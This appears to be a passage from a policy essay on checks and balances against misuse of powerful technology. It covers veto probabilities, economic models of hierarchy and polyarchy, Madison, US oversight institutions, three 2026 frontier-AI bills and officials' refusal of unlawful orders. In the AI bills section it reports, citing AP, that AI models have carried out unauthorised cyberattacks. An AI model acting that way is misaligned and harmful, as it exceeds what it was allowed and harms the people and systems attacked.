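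Suppose any one cable can hold up a bridge, each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of snapping on a given day, and workers replace broken cables overnight. A bridge with one cable lasts a year on average. With two, it falls only when both snap on the same day, about once in 365 years. With three, it lasts about 133,000 years.

Most of this depends on replacing broken cables overnight. Without repairs, a bridge with three cables lasts less than two years on average. Offices need repair too. If a faction captured a security service ten years ago and nobody has reformed it since, that service gives no protection when the next body is captured.

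The calculation also assumes that the cables snap independently. Three cables from one bad batch of steel may all snap in the same storm. Checks in a government can also fail together from a single cause, which is called correlated failure. One party may win the presidency and the legislature and then appoint the judges. A leader may purge every body that must sign an order, or one false intelligence report may deceive them all.

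Keep p at 0.1 for each of three bodies, but let one event capture all three with probability 0.05. For each body's total to stay at 0.1, its chance of going bad when that event does not happen must be about 0.053. The chance that all three are in dangerous hands is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

which is fifty times the independent figure of 0.001. More vetoes hardly help, since even ten of them would leave the risk at 0.05 if the same event captured all ten. Halving the chance of the shared event would roughly halve the risk. Even a shared event with a chance of one in a thousand would double the independent figure.

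It is hard to tell in advance whether the bodies go bad independently or together. Each one goes bad one time in ten either way, so its own record looks the same. Only a history of joint failures could distinguish the two cases, and few countries have a long one. It is more practical to ask who appoints the veto holders, who can dismiss them, and whether they all depend on the same source of information.

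### The price of a veto

Vetoes also stop needed actions. If each of three bodies independently approves a needed action with probability 0.9, all three approve it only 73 percent of the time. With ten bodies, the figure is 35 percent. People who design controls for nuclear weapons call their version of this tradeoff the always/never problem, because the weapons must always work on a lawful order and never without one.

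The table puts the risk and the price together, with the same invented numbers. The last column assumes that the bodies judge independently.

| Who can order a use | Misuse, independent bodies | Misuse, with a shared cause | Needed action approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| All three together | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.729 |
| Any two of three | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.972 |
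| Any one of three | 0.271 | 0.192 | 0.999 |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is safer than relying on a single body and blocks fewer needed actions. It is 28 times as risky as requiring all three to agree if the bodies are independent, but only slightly riskier if they are likely to fail together. In that case, a government that insists on unanimity gives up more than a quarter of its needed actions for very little extra safety.

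If the sponsors of a needed action can ask again after a refusal, and each body's second answer is independent of its first, each body's chance of approving rises to 0.99 and the chance that all three approve rises to 0.97. But a second request also helps proposals for misuse. If bodies approve misuse through bad judgement rather than bad intent, each one's chance of doing so rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and the chance that all three do rises from 0.001 to about 0.007.

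*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, final version 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations that choose projects. Everyone in its model means well but makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it likes to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, so one may accept a project that the other rejected. If each bureau or firm approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). These are the veto and separate-access formulas for two bodies. A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects (Type-I errors), and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones (Type-II errors).

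The two systems differ only over projects that get one yes and one no, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. The polyarchy is better if such projects are worth having on average. Let a be the share of projects that are good, g the gain from a good one, l the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a bureau or firm approves a good and a bad project. The polyarchy wins if

a × g × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × l × p₂(1 − p₂)

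With p₁ at 0.9 and p₂ at 0.1, the approval terms are equal and cancel out, leaving only how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. Suppose that 99 proposals in 100 are sound, but a bad one does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good. The right-hand side is then about ten times the left, so requiring both approvals is better. This is a reason to require several approvals for actions that could do great harm, such as firing a missile, and none for low-risk ones, such as opening a bakery.

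Sah and Stiglitz then let the decision makers adapt to the system they work in, which made the hierarchy less attractive. A firm in a polyarchy sets a stricter standard than a bureau that expects another bureau to check its work, because the firm knows that nobody will check its decisions and that other firms have already turned down some of the projects that reach it. In one worked case, where good and bad projects had equal stakes, the polyarchy did better whenever good projects were in the minority.

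Something similar could happen with vetoes if each holder signs assuming that somebody else has read the file. If this tripled each body's chance of approving misuse, from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that all three would approve it would rise from 0.001 to 0.027. That is a large increase, but three vetoes would still be safer than one careful body acting alone. They would lose that advantage only if each body's chance rose above about 0.46.

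It also matters whether a plan needs approval or goes ahead unless someone objects. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a project is equally likely to go ahead whether it needs approval from two units or can be stopped by an objection from either, as long as communication takes no time or money. In a government the two rules can differ a great deal, because a body whose consent is required can block a plan by saying nothing, while a body that has to object must hear of the plan in time, and a faction can hide it until then.

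If ending a programme requires everyone's agreement, any one faction can keep an abusive one running. With three bodies at p = 0.1, the chance that at least one would do so is 27 percent. To limit misuse, each body needs the power to halt a use, and restarting it should require all of them to agree.

How much agreement to require depends partly on cost. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best committee size and level of consensus by weighing the gains from further evaluation against its expense.

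Gratton and Morelli (2020), in *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, looked at politicians who care mainly about seeming competent. One proposes a reform and another can veto it. An incompetent proposer always proposes something, because doing nothing would reveal the incompetence. An incompetent veto holder cannot tell good reforms from bad ones, so they pass some and block others at random. If half of all politicians are competent and an incompetent veto holder passes 30 percent of reforms, adding the veto cuts the chance of a bad reform from 50 percent to 7.5 percent and the chance of a good one from 50 percent to 32.5 percent.

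Gratton and Morelli concluded that vetoes are most useful for decisions that voters find hard to judge and whose effects appear late. Weapons research and secret surveillance fit that description. But none of the politicians in their model wants to do harm, so the result applies more to blunders than to a faction that does harm deliberately.

### The unilateralist's curse

Separate access is dangerous even among people with good intentions. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered N agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. The action's true value, V, is unknown. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, one agent who is too optimistic is enough to cause harm. The chance of that is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p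 is now the chance that any one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent makes the wrong choice about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes the wrong choice is about 50 percent. The risk rises even if none of them is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic of the four decides for everybody, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

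The curse also works in reverse. When each agent can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides whether it happens. If V is +1 and three agents hold vetoes, this worthwhile action goes ahead only about 60 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed new members in the early years. They acknowledge that national interest explains some Council vetoes, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

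"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a principle under which well-meaning agents make themselves less likely to act alone. One of the three ways it gives to follow the principle is for agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails, because people may still disagree after a full discussion and because sharing the evidence is sometimes dangerous.

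Agents who cannot talk to one another can require stronger evidence before they act. Each asks what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, and acts only if the answer is still positive. If good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, and their values are typically about as large as the errors in the estimates, the best rule for four agents is to act only on an estimate above 1. In the example where V is −1, this cuts the chance that somebody acts wrongly from about 50 percent to 9 percent. A worthwhile action with V at +1 would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

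The last option is for agents to keep their own beliefs but defer to the group when they act. They can obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines. National law does not solve the problem between countries, because the country most optimistic about an action is the most likely to permit it.

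All three remedies depend on good faith. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a country that joins a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggest that the others might exclude it, but the excluded country would still have the technology. A government needs actual vetoes, backed by physical control of the weapon or system, to stop a faction that ignores the norm.

Bostrom and colleagues also raised a historical objection themselves, that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably opposed leaking them. They replied that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference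 to authority. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues from their concession about the historical record.

The objection is sound for leaks and inventions but weaker for weapons, because a history of mostly beneficial lone acts is little evidence about acts whose worst outcome is a destroyed city. Ellsberg's case suggests that using a technology should be distinguished from reporting on its use. If each of ten officials who know of an abuse would independently report it with probability 0.2, somebody reports it 89 percent of the time. Abuse is therefore harder to hide when several officials have separate access to the evidence, though it becomes more likely if each of them also has separate access to the weapon.

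### Bargains, bribes and the abolition of vetoes

The formulas give each body a fixed p, as if it decided independently, but real veto holders bargain. A legislature may approve a president's surveillance plan in return for a budget it wants, and an interior ministry may back a defence ministry's project because it expects support for its own. Two bodies that would each have refused on the merits can then both agree. Persson and colleagues saw this danger in parliamentary systems, where the legislature appoints the government, and argued that the rules of appointment must be designed to prevent collusion.

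A faction that captures the army can frighten judges and legislators into approving what they would otherwise have refused, so one body's failure can cause others to fail. Suppose each of three bodies has a 0.1 probability of failing on its own, but the first body's failure puts pressure on the others that raises the probability to 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third. The probability that all three fail in this order is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, forty times the 0.001 it would be if they failed independently.

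Vetoes can make bribery more expensive, because someone who wants to misuse a technology must buy every veto holder. If several bodies each have separate access, he need buy only the cheapest. But Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, found that checks can also make a president cheaper to bribe, because they reduce what he can take from office. Where a rich elite is well organised and institutions are weak, poor voters may therefore prefer an unchecked president who takes a share for himself but is too expensive for the elite to buy.

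Acemoglu and colleagues used this to explain why voters have chosen to remove checks. In December 1999, 72 percent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that gave legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez and abolished one chamber of the legislature. In Ecuador, 64 percent voted to strengthen the president in 2008, as did 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009. Supporters of the changes complained that an oligarchy controlled politics through the legislature. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged that the presidents' speeches never explicitly made the argument about cheaper bribes, so the cases fit the theory but don't confirm its mechanism.

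People may have a simpler motive for removing vetoes, because vetoes also block measures they want. Voters who see a legislature block a quarter of those measures may decide to do without it, and governments can argue for doing so in an emergency. A faction can also keep a veto and change who holds it. Hungary's ruling party could remove older judges by lowering their retirement age, so it did not need to persuade them.

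Even a modest chance that vetoes will be abolished can account for most of the risk. Suppose there are three independent vetoes, each with p at 0.1, and a 5 percent chance that one body gains the power to overrule the other two. The risk is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006, which is six times the risk if no veto could be removed. More than four fifths of that 0.006 comes from the cases in which one body can overrule the others.

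## Legislatures, courts and elections as checks on the executive

A constitution that relies on vetoes needs people who will defend them, because any faction that a veto obstructs has a reason to remove it. Madison took up this problem in three later *Federalist* essays, published in early 1788.

### Madison on separated powers

Opponents of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that holding all three in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", even if voters had chosen the holders. But he denied that the branches had to be completely separate. His opponents relied on the French writer Montesquieu, who took Britain as his model. The British king could veto laws and appointed the judges, so Madison concluded that Montesquieu objected only to one branch holding the whole power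 of another. Madison also reviewed the state constitutions and found that none kept the branches entirely separate, even when the text stated that they were.

A branch of government needs some power over the others to stop them, so some mixing of powers is necessary. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. Virginia's constitution declared the branches separate but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that its legislators had made a habit of deciding matters that belonged to the courts and directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council found in the 1780s that the legislature had changed judges' salaries and violated the right to trial by jury.

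In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposed using officeholders' self-interest to keep each branch of government in check. He argued that each branch should have as little say as possible over who sits in the others and what they earn, and that its members need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys being important will object when a president ignores the Senate, even if the senator doesn't care about the constitution. Madison still thought elections were the main control on a government and called the rest "auxiliary precautions".

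Madison expected the legislature to encroach on the other branches, because it controlled the money and its powers were hard to define. He therefore wanted to divide it into two houses and strengthen the executive. Weapons and surveillance systems shift power towards the executive, which commands the forces, runs the intelligence services and keeps the secrets. Legislators and judges often learn about a programme from the officials they oversee.

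### What each check needs

The times below are rough, and a frightened legislature can move much faster.

| Check | What sets it off | Information it needs | Time | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The yearly budget, or a vote to cut off funds | What the programme does and costs | Months | Agencies that spend the money |
| Legislation | Majorities in both houses, and the president's signature or two thirds of each house | Enough expertise to write a workable rule | Months to years | Agencies and firms under the law |
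| Appointments | A vacancy and a nomination | The nominee's record and loyalties | Weeks to months | The president |
| Inquiries | A committee's decision | A reason for suspicion | Months to years | Witnesses and holders of documents |
| Judicial review | A lawsuit by an injured party | Proof of the act and the injury | Days for a temporary order, often over a year for a final one | The executive |
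| Inspectors general | A complaint or an audit | Access to the agency's files | Months | Nobody, since they can only recommend |
| Federalism | A state's objection | Knowledge of what federal officials are doing | Days to refuse help, months to sue | Federal officials who need the state |
| Elections | The calendar | Whatever voters have heard | Two to six years | The losers, who must leave |

Legislatures, courts and voters can decide whether a programme exists, who runs it and under what rules, but they act too slowly to stop a single use that takes only minutes. A president can order a nuclear launch, or an agency can search a database, long before a committee meets.

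Congress's control of funding is a useful check on the executive because spending stops unless Congress approves it. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for American bombing in Cambodia from 15 August, and the bombing ended that day. This power is weaker once the government has bought a weapon. Officials can also look for money elsewhere. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but President Reagan's staff raised money for them from foreign governments and from secret arms sales to Iran.

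Legislation is slower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split the draft into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", and none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

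The Senate can reject a president's nominee but cannot make the president choose a better one, and an acting official can usually run the agency for 210 days or more in the meantime.

Congressional committees can summon witnesses and documents, as the Church Committee did in 1975 and 1976 when it exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. If a witness refuses, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. A committee can sue instead. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021, after the president he served had left office.

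Courts act only when someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. The Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls, though only the government knew whether it was.

Inspectors general work inside agencies and see files that outsiders don't, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

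Madison described the division of power between national and state governments as a "double security". State officials can refuse to help carry out a federal programme, and state attorneys general can sue. States do not control missiles, but they can obstruct a surveillance system that depends on local police or driving-licence records.

An election is the only check in the table that can remove a whole government. It is also the least precise, because voters judge a government on prices and wars as well as on a technology they may never have heard of.

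### When one party holds several branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians mostly identify with their party, whereas Madison assumed that a senator would identify with the Senate. A legislator's career depends on the party's reputation, which rises and falls with the president's, and gains little from the power of Congress as an institution. They concluded that the branches compete when different parties hold them and largely cooperate when one party holds them all. Congress has the same legal powers either way, but under one-party control few of the people who could use them want to. These checks can therefore fail together, because one election can give a single party control of several branches.

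Evidence that Congress checks the president more when the opposing party controls it is mixed for the mid-twentieth century and stronger for recent decades. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted major laws and well-publicised investigations from 1946 to 1990 and found about as many when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler used a record going back to 1898 and found that House committees investigated the executive much more when the opposition held the House, especially when the parties were far apart politically. The pattern was weaker in the Senate. The two findings are compatible because each party in Mayhew's period contained both liberals and conservatives, so a president could not count on his own party's support.

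Party loyalty can also weaken the states as a check. In 2026 a Republican legislator in Utah, Doug Fiefia, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee passed his bill without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's opposition did not stop Fiefia from later beating a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

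Legislators sometimes do act against a president of their own party. Republican leaders in Congress told Richard Nixon in August 1974 that he had lost the Senate's support, and he resigned. In early December 2026, committees of a Republican Congress questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia about chips that may have reached China, and the Senate Banking Committee was due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December. In both cases the scandal had become more dangerous to the president's party than an inquiry.

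Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the opposition powers of its own, so that oversight would not depend on who won the last election. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry. The opposition may abuse this power for publicity, but an inquiry cannot by itself block a needed action, so it does less harm than another veto would.

### Emergencies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he returned the mills at once. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion sorted presidential acts into three classes. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against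 what Congress has decided. Truman's seizure fell into the last class, since Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947.

Jackson's scheme makes the courts' protection depend on Congress, which has authorised a great deal. The Brennan Center for Justice has counted more than 120 statutory powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency. Judges can also infer consent when Congress has said little. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld the suspension of lawsuits against Iran, part of the deal that freed American hostages, largely because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. And when the executive cites military necessity, judges often lack the information or the courage to contradict it. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the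 West Coast. The Court did not disown that ruling until 2018.

Ending an emergency is harder than starting one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a simple vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, so Congress changed the act to require a resolution that the president may veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither got the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

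### The power to dismiss

Congress has often tried to keep sensitive functions out of the president's control by giving them to commissions whose members serve fixed terms. The members' independence depends on whether the president can dismiss them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that presidents could dismiss executive officers at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects competition and consumers, because it considered the commission's work mostly legislative and judicial. Congress then created many similar bodies. The Court later began to narrow the exception, and in *Seila Law* (2020) refused to extend it to an agency with a single director.

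On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the exception. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three and upheld President Trump's dismissal of the FTC's two Democratic members. He had dismissed them for disagreeing with his priorities, without alleging the misconduct that the law required. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if the president can dismiss the people who use that power. This argument is serious, because a faction that captures an agency whose leaders nobody can dismiss may stay in charge through several elections. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the old rule to keep some decisions at a distance from party politics.

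Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but warned that the ruling gave the president more than the power to enforce the law. Congress had also let these commissions write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them, and those powers, he wrote, "have just been reassigned to the President". A business that the White House dislikes might survive one hostile agency but not several acting together. Gorsuch added that Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority but needs two thirds of both houses to take it back, because a president will veto the bill. Trump welcomed the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

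The Court treated the central bank differently. On the same day, it ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could keep her post while her lawsuit continues. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stressed that the decision was narrow because it rested on Cook having had no chance to answer the accusations against her.

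The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress still has other tools. It could require a quorum, so that the Senate could disable a commission by confirming nobody, or require more than a bare majority for decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party must agree. A president who can dismiss the minority members could defeat the second rule unless the law defines the required majority as a share of all seats, including empty ones. Either rule would also make the commission easier to paralyse.

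### Whether law or politics restrains the executive

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, concluded from this sort of history that Madison's system has largely stopped working, because only the executive can act fast enough in a modern crisis. Congress passes broad laws afterwards, and judges defer until the crisis is over. In their view, politics restrains presidents instead. Presidents need public support, and people who distrust them will not give it, so presidents limit themselves by appointing members of the other party, publishing their reasons or inviting outside review. Posner and Vermeule thought the fear of dictatorship in the United States was exaggerated, partly because no democracy as rich as America had collapsed.

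There is good evidence that Congress struggles to limit the president's use of military force. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both houses passed an authorisation for military force. Presidents of both parties used it for two decades, including against groups that did not exist when it passed. In 2011 President Obama kept American aircraft over Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows without Congress's approval. His lawyers argued that the bombing did not count as "hostilities".

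The best reply is that politics matters but can't be separated from law. Pildes argued in *Law and the President* (2012) that presidents obey the law partly because the public, their own officials and their allies punish them for appearing lawless. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains how this could work. Citizens who dislike a ruler for different reasons need to agree on when to resist, and a well-known rule, such as a fixed term of office, lets them all recognize at the same time that the ruler has gone too far. Legal procedures also produce the facts that political punishment depends on. Kriner and Schickler estimated that twenty extra days of investigative hearings in a month lower a president's approval rating by about two and a half points.

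Truman's return of the steel mills supports this reply, as does Nixon's surrender of his tapes in 1974 after a unanimous Court ordered it. A February 2026 case supports both sides. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump gave up those tariffs, which had been in force for most of a year, and immediately announced a new one under a different law. But that law caps such tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling left him with less power than he had claimed.

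Political restraint is weakest for the technologies that matter most here. It requires the public to know what the executive did, but secret surveillance can go undetected for years. It also requires fair elections, which a ruler can undermine more easily by watching the opposition. What has happened in Hungary since 2010 makes a democracy's wealth a less reassuring safeguard. Court rulings restrain a president only if officials and soldiers act on them.

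### Three bills on frontier AI

As of early December 2026, three proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are before the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the head of such a regulator from dismissal, so whoever is president would control the new powers.

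Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act gives the government the least power. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to assess developers. Under the version that she and Obernolte introduced in July, an under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company facing an abusive order could show a court a clean report from its assessor. But the government could also revoke an assessor's licence, a power that Fathom (2026), a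 nonprofit that promotes this model, considers a strength. A hostile faction that gained control of these powers could suspend a company's work and threaten the licences of the experts best placed to contradict it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before they release an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. A faction that later controlled the licensing system could keep a model off the market by leaving the application unanswered, unless the law set a deadline. A court can order an agency to decide, but a company that is losing customers to a rival may prefer to give officials what they want than wait for a ruling.

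The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and the department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The White House reportedly already has an informal line to this centre. A hostile faction would inherit early knowledge of every leading model and the power to halt it. The timing adds to the risk because the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law in spring 2027, the safety standards would arrive around the 2028 presidential election.

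All three would leave stronger state laws in force, so a state could still impose its own rules if a captured regulator approved dangerous models. Those laws would not help a company whose model the regulator had banned out of spite.

All three bills give officials a veto over models, but officials can offer their approval in exchange for other things. The worst outcome would be a regulator that secretly approved models only if developers gave the president's circle special access to them.

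The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that safety laws of this kind could give the executive more discretion and let officials punish companies whose models produce content the officials dislike. It wants a clear numerical threshold, one designated agency, a judge's approval before any shutdown, and the burden of proof on the government. The July FRONTIER text includes numerical thresholds, but it applies them to a "foreseeable and material risk", so a Secretary would still have to judge a forecast. Cato also favours a federal law that overrides state AI rules, which would remove one check on a captured regulator.

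The case for the bills is that the models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) noted, and that the companies' September accord is voluntary. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Companies racing each other also have reason to take risks that fall mostly on other people, and none can safely slow down alone.

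The Cato Institute's own account of current executive power weakens its objection. It complained that the executive can already force a model off the market without publishing reasons, meeting a threshold or facing an appeal, and that Emil Michael of the White House task force had threatened to use export controls again on companies that do not "cooperate". The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who has proposed a separate bill on shutting down AI systems, concluded from the same episode, the June export order against Anthropic, that the Commerce Department had no suitable law to use. Both complaints support passing a statute. If Congress wrote a procedure and made it the only lawful route, a president who went around it would be acting where, in Justice Jackson's framework, presidential power is weakest. Cato's fear would be justified if Congress granted the power without such limits.

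Requiring a judge's approval need not make the government too slow. American law already lets the attorney general start urgent national security surveillance first and apply for court approval within seven days. A halting order could also take effect immediately and lapse if no judge approved it in time. Of the changes under discussion, requiring a judge's approval would probably do the most to reduce the power a hostile faction inherits, because it gives a veto to someone the president cannot dismiss.

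Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. They won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills will still need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and any new law will need either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto. An override takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Democrats also have a reason to be cautious about legislating, since they would be giving new powers to an administration they distrust.

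From January the Democrats can issue subpoenas and reject nominees by majority vote, neither of which needs the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue. But committee chairs guard their territory too. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

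## Refusal by soldiers and officials

A president who wants to seal off a parliament needs people to drive the trucks, guard the doors and run the computers, and those people can refuse. David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his soldiers like men, through their opinions. Subordinates therefore have a kind of veto that doesn't depend on a constitution. They can use it within minutes, while courts and legislatures usually take weeks to act.

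Open disobedience is the riskiest way for a soldier or official to refuse an order. Delay is safer, because an official who asks for an order in writing or sends it to the lawyers can claim to be doing the job properly. Officials can also leak an order while outsiders may still be able to stop it. Resigning makes the objection public but leaves a vacancy that may go to someone willing to obey. In October 1973 President Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

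Joint resignations are harder to work around than individual ones. In January 2021, President Trump considered putting Jeffrey Clark, an official who supported his claims of election fraud, in charge of the Justice Department. The department's leaders told Trump they would resign together if he did, and he dropped the plan.

### Why each person watches the others

Refusing alone is dangerous and usually useless, so people who dislike an order try to guess what their colleagues will do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a riot to show how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. The same reasoning applies equally well to an army.

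Suppose ten officers receive an unlawful order. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if one other officer has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first refusal sets off the second, and soon all ten have refused. Now suppose the second officer is slightly more cautious and needs two others to refuse first. The first officer refuses, nobody follows, and nine out of ten obey. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, so a survey the day before would have shown almost no difference between them.

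Refusals spread only if the officers also know about one another's. A ruler can therefore stop the spread by cutting the telephones, without changing anyone's mind. A public event that everyone sees at once can set off the first refusals.

Fear of punishment affects the thresholds. Let q be the chance, in an officer's estimate, that the attempt will fail. An officer who obeys a failed attempt gets d years in prison, and one who refuses to join a successful attempt gets c years. Someone who cares only about staying out of prison refuses if

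q × d > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (c + d)

If c is 10 and d is 5, the officer refuses only if the chance of failure is above 67 percent. If d is 15, the threshold drops to 40 percent. In a country that never punishes officers for obeying, d is zero and the officer never has a self-interested reason to refuse, though he or she might still refuse out of conscience.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly that had rejected his budget and was trying to impeach several officials. When he raised the idea of martial law at a dinner in March 2024, his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, objected. By September Yoon had moved Shin to another post and given the ministry to Kim Yong-hyun, a friend from high school. When asked about martial law at his confirmation hearing, Kim questioned whether the military would obey.

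Yoon declared martial law on live television at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office beforehand, but several testified that he told them of his decision rather than asking for their views (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). About an hour later General Park An-su, the martial law commander, issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's.

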